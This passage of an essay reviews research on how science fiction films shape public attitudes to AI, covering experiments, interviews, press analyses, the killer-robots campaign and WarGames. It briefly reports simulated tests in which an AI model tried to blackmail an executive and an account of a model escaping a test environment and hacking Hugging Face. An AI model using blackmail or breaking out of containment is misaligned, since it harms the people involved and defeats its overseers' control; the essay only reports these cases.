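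If the result holds outside the survey, putting a picture of the Terminator beside a calm article about hospital software may change few minds, but putting it beside a warning about extinction could strengthen the warning. However, participants saw each picture only once and gave their opinions immediately. Most adults have also seen the Terminator many times, so one more picture could have little effect.

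Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young ran a similar test on weapons that choose their own targets, a subject where fear of robots seems more likely to matter. Critics had accused campaigners against these weapons of scaring the public by calling them "killer robots". In an early analysis, described on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter compared the answers of 500 Americans asked about "autonomous weapons" with those of 500 asked about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference, and nearly 40% of the whole sample were strongly opposed to the weapons. Most people opposed them under either name, so the label clearly didn't create the opposition, though a comparison this size could miss a difference of five or six percentage points.

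Carpenter and Young published a test of priming on the same subject in 2018 and summarised it on the political science site Good Authority. In the test, 1,000 Americans marked which films and series they had seen on a list of popular science fiction. Half did this before answering the questions about weapons, and half did it afterwards.

The order made no significant difference across the whole sample. Only the most devoted science fiction fans showed either the link between viewing and opposition or the extra effect of the reminder.

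That result combines correlational and experimental evidence. The link between viewing and opposition has the same weakness as any survey result, because Carpenter and Young did not decide who became a fan. But they randomised the order of the questions, so the stronger opposition among fans who were asked about films first is better evidence that the reminder had an effect. Even so, someone who has just ticked a long list of robot films and is then asked about robot weapons might guess what the survey is about and answer accordingly.

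The researchers also let people explain their views in their own words. People gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons for not leaving decisions about killing to machines, and few mentioned science fiction. People don't always know what influenced them, but these reasons make sense without any film. Good Authority attributes most of the opposition to the weapons themselves.

### Whether it matters that the robot is made up

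Fictional robots usually differ from real ones in appearance, abilities and behaviour, so it is hard to know which difference people react to. In *Attitudes toward robots*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Naneva (2021) kept the robots the same and changed only what people believed about them.

Everyone watched the same six-minute video, in which three robots helped elderly people with tasks such as grocery shopping. The robots were real and came from a European research project. Naneva told one group this and said the video was part of a documentary. She told the other group that it came from a short science fiction film and that the robots were remote-controlled props. The analysis covered 136 people.

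| Measure | Told the robots were fictional | Told they were real | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to using these robots (1–5) | 3.24 | 3.79 | Yes |
| Expected enjoyment of these robots (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.72 | No |
| Anxiety about these robots (1–5) | 2.77 | 2.61 | No |
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots | 16.81 | 14.51 | Yes |
| Negative attitude to robots' influence on society | 14.08 | 12.76 | No |
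| Negative attitude to emotion in dealing with robots | 16.41 | 14.28 | Yes |

The last column uses a stricter threshold than usual because making many comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance. A test of automatic associations, which compared robots with humans, also found no difference between the groups.

People liked the robots less when they thought they were fictional, but they weren't noticeably more anxious about them. Disappointment may explain this better than fear. Someone who has just learned that a helpful robot is a prop has less reason to think using it is a good idea. The scale closest to fear of losing control, which covered robots' influence on society, showed no clear difference. Naneva had also removed its most relevant statement, that robots will dominate society in the future, to make the scale more consistent.

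The experiment needs repeating because Naneva excluded 94 of the original 230 participants, including 70 who spent less than 18 seconds on the page where they could read whether the robots were real. Spending so little time there is a sensible reason to exclude someone, but Naneva chose the cut-off after collecting the data.

Another of Naneva's experiments used famous film robots. Fifty-six people ranked five robots by how suitable they were for jobs such as cooking, surgery and looking after an elderly person. Half saw fictional robots, including C-3PO from *Star Wars*, RoboCop and Sonny from *I, Robot*. The others saw real ones, such as Honda's Asimo. The ranking was a pretext to get people to look at the pictures before they answered questions about robots in general. The two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly.

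However, people rated the fictional robots as more good and less evil than the real ones, by 5.2 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. When Naneva adjusted for this, people who had seen real robots had more positive automatic associations than those who had seen fictional ones, though their stated attitudes were no different. The adjustment is debatable because film robots may affect attitudes partly by being likeable, in which case adjusting for likeability removes part of what the experiment was meant to measure.

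The choice of pictures also limits what the experiment can show about fear. Naneva wanted each fictional robot to resemble a real one in how friendly, safe and good it seemed. No real robot matched the Cyberman, a villain from *Doctor Who*, so she left it out. In a preliminary study, people had rated it far more hostile and threatening than robots such as C-3PO and Sonny.

Real robots can unsettle people even without fiction. In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) randomly assigned 160 people to watch one of five short online videos. Four showed robots from the engineering company Boston Dynamics, either the humanlike Atlas or the doglike Spot. In two of these, a person mistreated the robot, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

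People who watched Atlas or Spot associated robots with more discomfort than those who watched the Roomba, but they were also more hopeful about AI. On a seven-point scale, their hopes averaged 5.3 after Atlas and 5.5 after Spot, compared with 4.9 after the Roomba. Their overall concerns about AI were not significantly higher. When the researchers combined the Boston Dynamics videos and examined each concern separately, worry about jobs was clearly higher. Worry that people will lose control of powerful AI was also higher, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

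An impressive machine may therefore make people both more hopeful and more uneasy, which a single question about whether they like AI would not show. But only about 30 people watched the Roomba, and everyone in the study watched a video, so the Roomba could have lowered both feelings rather than the other robots raising them.

The mistreatment videos are relevant to escape stories, which often show a robot suffering before it gets out. People who saw someone mistreat Atlas thought it deserved more compassion and protection than people who saw it unharmed did, but they did not think it was significantly more conscious. Küster and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that people can give a robot moral standing without first deciding that it has a mind. A viewer of *Ex Machina* could likewise want Ava to go free without knowing whether she feels anything.

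### What frightening articles can do

A 2026 experiment suggests that opinions about AI can change in one sitting, so firm opinions may not explain the weak results from pictures and labels. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested humanlike wording, which had little or no effect, but it also included 97 people who read a "Doomsday" packet of three real articles about the dangers of AI.

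One article was a paper on catastrophic risks from AI. Another reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about the technology. The last described simulated tests in which an AI model tried to blackmail an executive. After reading them, people thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, was more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

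The result for loss of control was inconclusive, partly because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. One of the earlier statements was that people may become overly reliant on AI, and one of the later ones was that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The later statements were harder to accept, and average agreement fell in every group: by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, by 0.29 and 0.41 points in the two groups that read neutral articles about language models, and by about 0.7 points in the two that read about recommendation systems. The smaller fall among Doomsday readers may mean that the warnings raised worry about control, but the researchers report no test of that comparison.

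The study compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change could come from people guessing what results the researchers wanted. Still, a few pages of text apparently changed some opinions about AI within an hour. Unlike *The Terminator*, the articles give reasons to worry about real systems. A film has more emotional force and offers a more memorable example, but its audience knows the events are invented. These experiments don't show whether a frightening film would affect opinions more like the articles or more like the picture of Skynet.

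### The missing trial

No known experiment has used *Ex Machina* or another frightening film about a robot's escape. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that, compared with the film they chose, stories in which a new technology is the dangerous result of human hubris might produce more negative attitudes. *Ex Machina*, with its overconfident inventor, would be a good test of this.

The closest study is *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence* (Dorfling, 2020), a master's dissertation from the University of South Africa. It surveyed people from online film groups who had already seen *I, Robot* or *Chappie*, a 2015 film about a robot that becomes conscious. Dorfling concluded that the films affected attitudes only briefly and had little influence on fears and expectations. Viewers used them to visualise ideas about AI that they had picked up elsewhere. This fits the other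 evidence that films mainly give people images of AI. But the viewers were volunteers who had chosen the films themselves, and some could have watched them years earlier, so they may have misremembered how they felt.

A proper trial would randomly assign adults from the general public to at least three films. One group would watch *Ex Machina*, another an equally tense thriller in which a human prisoner deceives a captor and escapes, and a third a gentle robot film such as *Robot and Frank*. If fear of AI rose after *Ex Machina* but not after the human thriller, the cause would be the robot rather than the suspense. Comparing the two robot films would show whether any robot has this effect or only a dangerous one.

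A fourth group could watch *Ex Machina* without its last few minutes, seeing Ava get out of her room but not seeing her abandon Caleb. Garland wanted viewers to take the machine's side, and the ending gives them the strongest reason not to. Comparing responses to the two versions would show whether Ava's treatment of Caleb turns sympathy into fear.

The questions should separate fears that a general question about AI would combine. Viewers could become more worried about a machine that deceives its keepers, about technology companies that collect private data, or about neither. They might also become more willing to give robots rights. The researchers should ask how likely people think each danger is, how much it frightens them, and whether they want the government to act. One of these answers can change without the others, just as the students formed a clearer picture of robots but their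 willingness to use them did not change.

All participants should answer the same questions a few weeks before the film, straight afterwards, two weeks later and several months later. The first round should include questions on many unrelated topics so that people don't guess the purpose. The researchers should publish their rules for excluding participants before the study starts, to avoid the problem with Naneva's cut-off.

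Such a trial would need far more than 56 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 for three films. They would need fewer if they adjusted for people's answers from before the film. They would also have to find people who hadn't seen *Ex Machina*, who may not be typical viewers because the film is well known and more than a decade old.

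People in a screening room also watch more attentively than people at home, and they didn't choose the film. A streaming service could test the effect of more ordinary viewing by offering the film free to randomly chosen customers and surveying everyone months later, including those who never watched it. Many customers would ignore the offer, which would dilute the effect, so the trial would need a much larger sample.

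### From one viewer to the public

Even a clear effect on viewers could be too small to notice in the public as a whole. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of adults see a film and that it raises their fear of AI by 0.2 standard deviations. If nobody else is affected, the average for all adults rises by:

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 standard deviations

Suppose that half of adults counted as worried before the film and that levels of fear follow a bell curve. This effect would raise the share who are worried from 50% to about 58% among people who saw the film, and to about 50.4% among all adults. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would miss the 0.4-point change.

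Pew found that concern rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023. By the same arithmetic, that is a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations on a bell curve, or 36 times the effect in the illustration. A film with an effect of 0.2 could not produce that shift even if every adult in the country watched it.

A whole genre could do more than a single film. Twenty films with the same audience and the same effect would raise the average by 0.2 standard deviations if the effects lasted and added up. People who hadn't seen the films could also pick up the fear from friends or newspapers. But some of the twenty might resemble *Robot and Frank* and leave people no more afraid, or even less afraid. The calculation also depends heavily on how long the effects last, and the longest follow-up in any of these experiments was 16 days, when Appel and colleagues questioned their students again.

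## Interviews: how people use films to think about AI

Interviewers can ask people what they mean by an answer such as "Terminator", which surveys usually leave unclear. The most detailed interviews on this subject are in *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), a study of how 60 university students in Budapest drew on science fiction when talking about AI and robots. Pinter (spelled Pintér in Hungarian publications) reviewed earlier research as background for the project.

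### Imagining a future and expecting it

Vicsek and Pinter's team interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were aged 19 to 23. None was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

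The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad long-term future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Most research on fear of AI doesn't distinguish between what people can imagine and what they expect. Someone who can describe a war between humans and robots in detail may be sure it will never happen, and researchers who asked only a single question about "the future of AI" wouldn't learn that.

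Before running their online survey, Horstmann and Krämer interviewed 13 students about social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. Nine students mentioned robot films, and seven mentioned fears of robots rising against humans. Yet 12 of the 13 said they expected robots not to have a will or consciousness of their own. So at least six students mentioned the fear of an uprising while expecting robots to have no will of their own, though they may have been imagining the uprising in a more distant future.

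The Budapest students were young, educated and living in a capital city, and Vicsek and Pinter warn against generalising from them statistically. It isn't clear which way their age would bias the results. The 2015 American survey by Liang and Lee suggests that younger and better-educated people fear AI less. But Pintér describes an Italian survey in which people born between 1997 and 2003 feared it much more than older people, perhaps partly because they had grown up with *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. The students' nationality may matter less, since they referred only to Western films and series.

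### Films as shorthand

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, a far higher share than in the 2020 American survey, where about one person in ten named a science fiction portrayal. But the students had many more chances to mention it in an hour of conversation than survey respondents had in one line on a form. They were also asked to imagine a terrible future with robots, which is likely to bring films to mind.

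Many students thought first of *The Terminator*. Others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*, a series about technology going wrong. Vicsek and Pinter don't report any mention of *Ex Machina* in the interviews. The students talked more about uprisings and machine dictatorships than about a captive machine escaping.

In about a third of the interviews, people gave a title instead of describing what they meant. One student, asked to imagine a bad distant future, answered "Like the Matrix!" Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, had already described people using fiction as shorthand this way. They ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small things. Participants named more than 40 books and films, and "Frankenstein" came up in about half the groups.

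People can use the same shorthand on either side of an argument. Some used "Frankenstein" to say that scientists were meddling with nature. One woman mentioned "Frankenfoods", the tabloid name for GM crops, because she found it ridiculous, and she joked about monster carrots chasing people down the street. A researcher who only counted references to Frankenstein would have wrongly classed her as frightened.

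Hughes and Kitzinger also compared the three technologies. The figures for newspapers come from their analysis of six months of the British press.

| Technology | Press articles that mentioned fiction | What people mainly drew on | Worry in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 26% | Fiction | Lowest |
| Stem cells and cloning | 13% (human genetics) | News, plus many films | In between |
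| GM crops | 9% | News | Highest |

This order is the opposite of what we would expect if science fiction were the main source of fear. But three technologies are too few to show that fiction calms people, and many participants had barely heard of nanotechnology, which could explain why they didn't worry about it. When people defended a fear, they usually pointed to real events, such as the thalidomide scandal, mad cow disease or the invasion of Iraq. They objected to GM crops more because of corporate profits and a lack of public consultation than because of any story.

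Only one of the 20 groups fitted the stereotype of a public that mistakes films for facts. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and took their idea of human cloning entirely from films. They thought a clone would be the same age as the original and would blink whenever the original did. When the facilitator explained the science, they concluded that the films had misled them and said scientists should educate people like them.

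### Whether people know what has influenced them

Of the 60 Budapest students, only eight said that science fiction had not influenced their ideas about AI, and seven of those eight (88%) had mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter take this as a sign that people who feel unaffected may still draw on the films. Of the other 52 students, 43 (83%) had mentioned science fiction unprompted. The comparison is rough because the first group is so small, but whether students thought science fiction had influenced them was evidently a poor guide to whether they would mention it.

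The seven may still have been right, since people can use a reference without being influenced by it. Someone might say "Skynet" only because everybody understands it. Hughes and Kitzinger warn that what people say about influence is partly a way of presenting themselves. Most people in their groups said that frightening fiction didn't affect them but readily believed that it affected children and less mature viewers. The Hungarian students were more willing to admit an influence, perhaps because the interviewers had asked them to reflect on it.

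Some students had picked up the plots without watching the films, and a survey would count them as non-viewers. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who had never got into science fiction, knew about machine takeovers from other people and internet jokes.

### The imagination gap

Students described bad futures in the form of stories. One imagined cities in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, after which the survivors might live in small communities under a robot dictatorship. He said this probably came from a film whose title he couldn't remember. Another used *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything for people, to explain how miserable it would be to have nothing useful to do.

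The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, such as better healthcare and education and more security in every country. When students went into detail, they tended to stay close to the present, with robots washing the dishes or a house that obeyed spoken commands. Few students mentioned a film in this part of the interview, and the only titles Vicsek and Pinter list are *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*.

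People can describe bad futures with AI easily and in detail but struggle to describe good ones, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the AI futures imagination gap. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Fewer said the good one was, and some of them may have been expressing a wish. One said the positive future was easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen. The researchers therefore also looked at how fully and vividly each student had described the two futures, though they don't publish a measure of this.

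They attribute the gap to a shortage of stories about good futures. They think people who can't describe a future they want will have trouble demanding it, so public debate will be mostly about preventing harm.

The gap is fairly convincing, but its cause is less certain. People might find disasters easier to describe on any subject, because a disaster needs only one thing to go wrong, while a good society has to work in many ways at once. To separate this from the effect of films, researchers would have to ask the same students about a technology with fewer famous disaster stories. Films also contain plenty of helpful robots. In the Iranian study of 108 screen robots, most servants were loyal, and many of the students described roughly this kind of robot when they imagined a good future. The students may therefore have borrowed more from films than they mentioned. But such films rarely show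 how a whole society with those robots would work.

With some help, people may also quickly become able to imagine good futures with AI. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, Hermann (2026) describes guiding a group of five people at a workshop as they invented one. People in her earlier workshops had talked a lot about flying cars and household robots. This group first listed the uses of AI they wanted, then planned a day in the life of a teenager named Kai, whose society uses AI mostly in the background. The exercise took only an hour, and one man said he had never thought so positively about the future. This is one group, described by the person who led it, but it suggests that some people lack practice at imagining good futures more than they lack films about them. Vicsek and Pinter recommend a similar exercise called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and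 works backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

### Exaggerated and far away

Most students did not expect a disaster, even if they could picture one vividly. Six said that science fiction was entirely unrealistic and two that it was highly realistic. The typical view was that the films contain some truth but are, as one student put it, "terribly amplified". Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. One woman first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection decided that things wouldn't turn out that way.

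Students generally placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, although the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years. Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem distant. Films could therefore make a danger familiar while also making it seem like somebody else's problem. The students worried about milder versions of the same plots, such as dependence on machines, but said less about immediate problems such as biased algorithms, especially in the first round of interviews.

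A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so negative that they became more positive about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Vicsek and Pinter don't say exactly how many students reacted this way, and the effect is probably uncommon. It could still help explain why some surveys find no overall link between watching science fiction and opinions about AI, because these viewers would partly cancel out those the films frighten.

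Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. They inferred this from the interviews and did not count how often it happened. The woman who laughed about monster carrots is one example from Britain. Experts may do the same. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2024), Jennifer Chubb and colleagues interviewed specialists, many of whom assumed that the public associated AI with a robot uprising. Almost all said that superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, belonged more to fiction than to reality. Its resemblance to fiction is not a good reason to think so, though they may have had good technical reasons.

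In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, Kitzinger (2010) accused experts of using fiction to dismiss other people's worries. The Hungarian study raises the possibility that people also use fiction to dismiss their own.

Many people who take the danger seriously try to distance themselves from *The Terminator*. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug thinks it is more honest to admit the resemblance, and would say that the films' threat from rogue AI is real, except for the time travel. That answer is easy to understand, but an audience like the Budapest students, who already think *The Terminator* is exaggerated, might think the warning is exaggerated too.

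### What changed when people could use AI

In the first round of interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, so science fiction was often their main source of ideas. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they based their expectations more on what these programs could do. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, and were more likely to say they relied less on films.

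Some students thought that using AI showed how much the films exaggerated, while others reasoned that if ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might not be so far-fetched. Students in both rounds still turned to science fiction when they imagined a bad future. The two rounds involved different people, and Vicsek and Pinter don't give separate counts of film references for each, so the size of the change is unknown.

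Other research fits the idea that films matter most when people have few other sources of information. *From tools to thieves* (2025) sorted thousands of metaphors that Americans used for AI. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8%. Pintér also describes a 2013 study in which people met a real robot designed for city streets. Films had given them both high expectations and fears of being replaced or subjugated, but these became more realistic during the meeting.

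Fear won't necessarily fall, however, if films lose some of their influence. Hughes and Kitzinger thought people in their focus groups might have had little use for fiction about GM crops because the subject already affected them personally, through their food or the countryside. Yet GM crops worried them most. Around 2021, AI was in some ways like nanotechnology in those focus groups, in that many people knew it mainly from stories. It has since become more like GM food, which people encounter in daily life and read about in the news. That would be consistent with the rise in concern that Pew recorded in 2023, when ordinary people were first getting real experience of AI.

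News of a real incident can also make the films seem relevant again. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups, held in July and August, that tested messages in favour of AI regulation. The first round's script cited the heads of AI companies to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

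They then began to mention films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. The script had used the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood", so the references weren't entirely spontaneous. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the incident. Still, the films had been available to these people all their lives, and they found the catastrophe believable only after hearing about a real incident. Participants in the first round had also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they did not need to believe in the film version to want controls on AI.

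## News, campaigns and politics: where the films turn up

The people in the American focus groups learned about the Hugging Face incident from a researcher's script, but most people would hear of such an incident from journalists, campaigners or politicians, any of whom might mention *The Terminator* to explain it. These mentions leave a written record, so researchers can check whether references to science fiction and fear of AI rose together, and who brought up the films in an argument.

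### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017) traced hopes and fears about AI in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

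Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. But the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

The newspaper labels its articles with keywords, and Fast and Horvitz measured how closely each keyword was associated with AI in successive periods of about five years. The association with "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s. By 2010–2015, the keywords most closely tied to AI included "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "doomsday".

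The timing of the fear fits warnings from scientists better than it fits films. If films had been driving the fear, we would expect the two trends to rise together. Coverage of AI rose sharply in late 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. A 2015 article attributed similar worries to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

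The mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same study found that mentions of AI in fiction also became more common. Both findings can be true because a keyword describes a whole article, whereas the workers could mark a passing reference in one paragraph. The newspaper also published few articles about AI in the early 1990s, so a handful of film and book reviews could have produced a strong association.

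Fast and Horvitz also used fictional examples to define the fear, describing it as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". A worker who followed that description closely might have marked a review of *Ex Machina* as expressing fear about real AI.

The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in 30 years, fewer than eight a year, and a mention counted if a single worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern.

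Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. But they used a program trained on the newspaper paragraphs, so it could have repeated any confusion between films and real warnings.

### How often the news shows a robot

Critics often complain that the news illustrates AI with humanoid robots, whatever the article is about. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues tested this in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, using 818 images from six German newspapers and magazines. The images came from articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle, published in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers recorded every kind of object in each image, so an image of a scientist with a robot counted in both categories.

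| Share of pictured objects | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

Most of the people pictured were the subjects of the articles, such as scientists, managers and artists. Many images contained more than one object, so the share of images with a robot was somewhat higher than the share in the table, but it can't have been more than about 23% in 2019 or 10% in the later period.

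The robots that did appear were mostly humanoid, much like the ones in films. The share was about 80% in 2019 and 97% in the later period. They often illustrated articles about AI in general, or about a training method common in robotics. Only 8% of illustrated articles about generative AI, such as chatbots, showed a robot. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have changed journalists' idea of what AI looks like. ChatGPT also gave picture editors a real product to show.

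German broadsheets may be unusually restrained. The Royal Society found that many British outlets favoured the Terminator for articles about AI safety, and the German study did not analyse tabloids or websites. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also cite an automated analysis of news images collected by a website about AI. Robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. In another study they cite, people appeared in 72% of AI images in the New York Times and 85% in China Daily, but images of AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot.

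The complaint is therefore partly right. These German papers usually illustrated articles about AI with pictures of people, but when they did show a robot, it almost always had a humanlike body. People could still remember the robot pictures better, even though they were less common.

### The films in the press of 2026

Journalists were still using the same films in the summer of 2026. In *AI might be watching you* (2026), an Associated Press guide to films and series published by ABC News, Jake Coyle and Lindsey Bahr joke that AI is taking over the world "in the metaphorical sense — for now, at least". They call *The Terminator* perhaps the "preeminent cinematic vision" of a world heading for AI rule, and quote its director, James Cameron: "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen".

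Their other choices are more varied. In *WALL-E*, people have handed all their thinking to computers, which is closer to passive loss of control. In a 2021 animated comedy, a phone assistant leads a robot uprising, and the head of the company that made it admits it was a mistake to give stolen data to a very intelligent AI "as part of an unregulated tech monopoly". Garland made a similar complaint about technology companies in *Ex Machina*.

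Two days later, the South China Morning Post (2026) ran a version of the guide, claiming that the films "strikingly foretell the tech's consequences". The newspaper's keywords for the article include *Ex Machina*, Garland and the three lead actors. Calling a film a prophecy goes further than using it to introduce a subject. No real AI has started a nuclear war after people tried to switch it off, as Skynet does.

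The guide is poor evidence that the events of 2026 led journalists to return to the films. Coyle and Bahr say Cameron gave his warning "recently", but the article they link to is from 2023, so some of their text may be that old too. The guide also ran in both outlets, so researchers who simply count articles could mistake one piece of writing for a trend.

News reports refer to fiction more briefly. Ortutay and Sanders use the phrase "once the stuff of science fiction" to show how much has changed, without suggesting that any particular plot will come true.

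### The campaign that tried to avoid the Terminator

Campaigners have more reason than journalists to frighten people, and the phrase "killer robots" sounds chosen to do so. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of organisations that want a ban on autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) uses interviews with leading advocates and observations of key campaign events to examine how science fiction was related to their work.

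In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter had already defended the campaign against the charge of scaremongering. Carpenter wrote that the media were using *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to report on autonomous weapons as early as 2007, six years before the campaign began. According to Carpenter, the hype led established disarmament organisations to refuse a request for help from a group of worried scientists and philosophers. The organisations feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears.

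Science fiction may therefore have delayed the campaign by making a serious subject look silly. The scientists' own argument did not depend on science fiction. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who co-founded their group, asked in 2008 how a machine could tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013 and took the name its critics were likely to use anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, thought it was best to mention science fiction first and then move on to the real world. In reports and meetings with governments, campaigners talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". They kept "killer robots" for the press and the public, although Americans opposed the weapons about equally whichever term was used. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

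At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons. According to Good Authority, no campaigner against the weapons mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator in the formal debate. The speakers who referred to science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to make the campaigners' arguments look like hype. Nils Melzer, a security expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons. The Wall Street Journal illustrated its report on the meeting with a still from *RoboCop* under a headline about "Judgment Day", and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*.

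The campaign did not avoid films completely. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, said its first press release made clear it was not talking about the Terminator. But Carpenter's 2016 article cites two pieces Wareham wrote in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch. Carpenter points out that news editors often choose headlines without asking the writer, but that explanation is less convincing for an organisation's own website. Wareham may have been following Garlasco's advice and using a familiar film to get attention.

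In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributes most of the science fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers. Carpenter also suggests that when specialists disagree about a matter of life and death, a silly film reference can ease the tension and remind them that they belong to the same community. Such references, like the British woman's joke about monster carrots, are not meant to frighten anyone.

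### Reagan and WarGames

The best-documented case of a film influencing American computer policy is *WarGames* (1983). Its teenage hero breaks into a military computer, thinks he is playing a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and nearly starts a real one. The computer has a voice but no humanlike body.

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the screening with Nancy Reagan, whom he had known since childhood. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about something else, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey reported that "the problem is much worse than you think".

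The journalist Fred Kaplan found this story while researching his book *Dark Territory* and told it to Knowledge at Wharton. Reagan's question prompted a series of memos and meetings that led to a directive on computer security, which he signed on 17 September 1984. MEL Magazine's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* adds the memories of people involved, including Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening. He recalls that the room was quiet afterwards until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?", so she may have been the first to ask the famous question.

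Congressional committees also watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and members described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions* reports that legislators screened it while developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing Washington policy.

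Even so, the danger predated the film. In 1967 the computer scientist Willis Ware warned in a classified paper that networked computers would be vulnerable to intruders. When the film's writers asked him whether an outsider could get into a closed military system, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home. Ware's warning had little effect in the Defense Department until the president saw the danger dramatized in the film.

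David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". Experts advise film-makers partly because a frightening film can win attention and money for a problem they already take seriously. In such cases, the film brings an expert's fear to politicians' attention, contrary to the common complaint that film-makers invented the fear.

Reagan's directive also addressed only one of the two dangers in *WarGames*, an outsider breaking into a computer and a machine being left in charge of nuclear war. It dealt with hostile governments, terrorists and criminals gaining access to computers. General James Hartinger, who commanded the base that the film's writers visited, liked the warning about machines and told them that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes that the film also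 led both superpowers to put more people in charge of their weapons, but he offers no evidence. The film's documented influence is therefore on computer security rather than on loss of control to AI.

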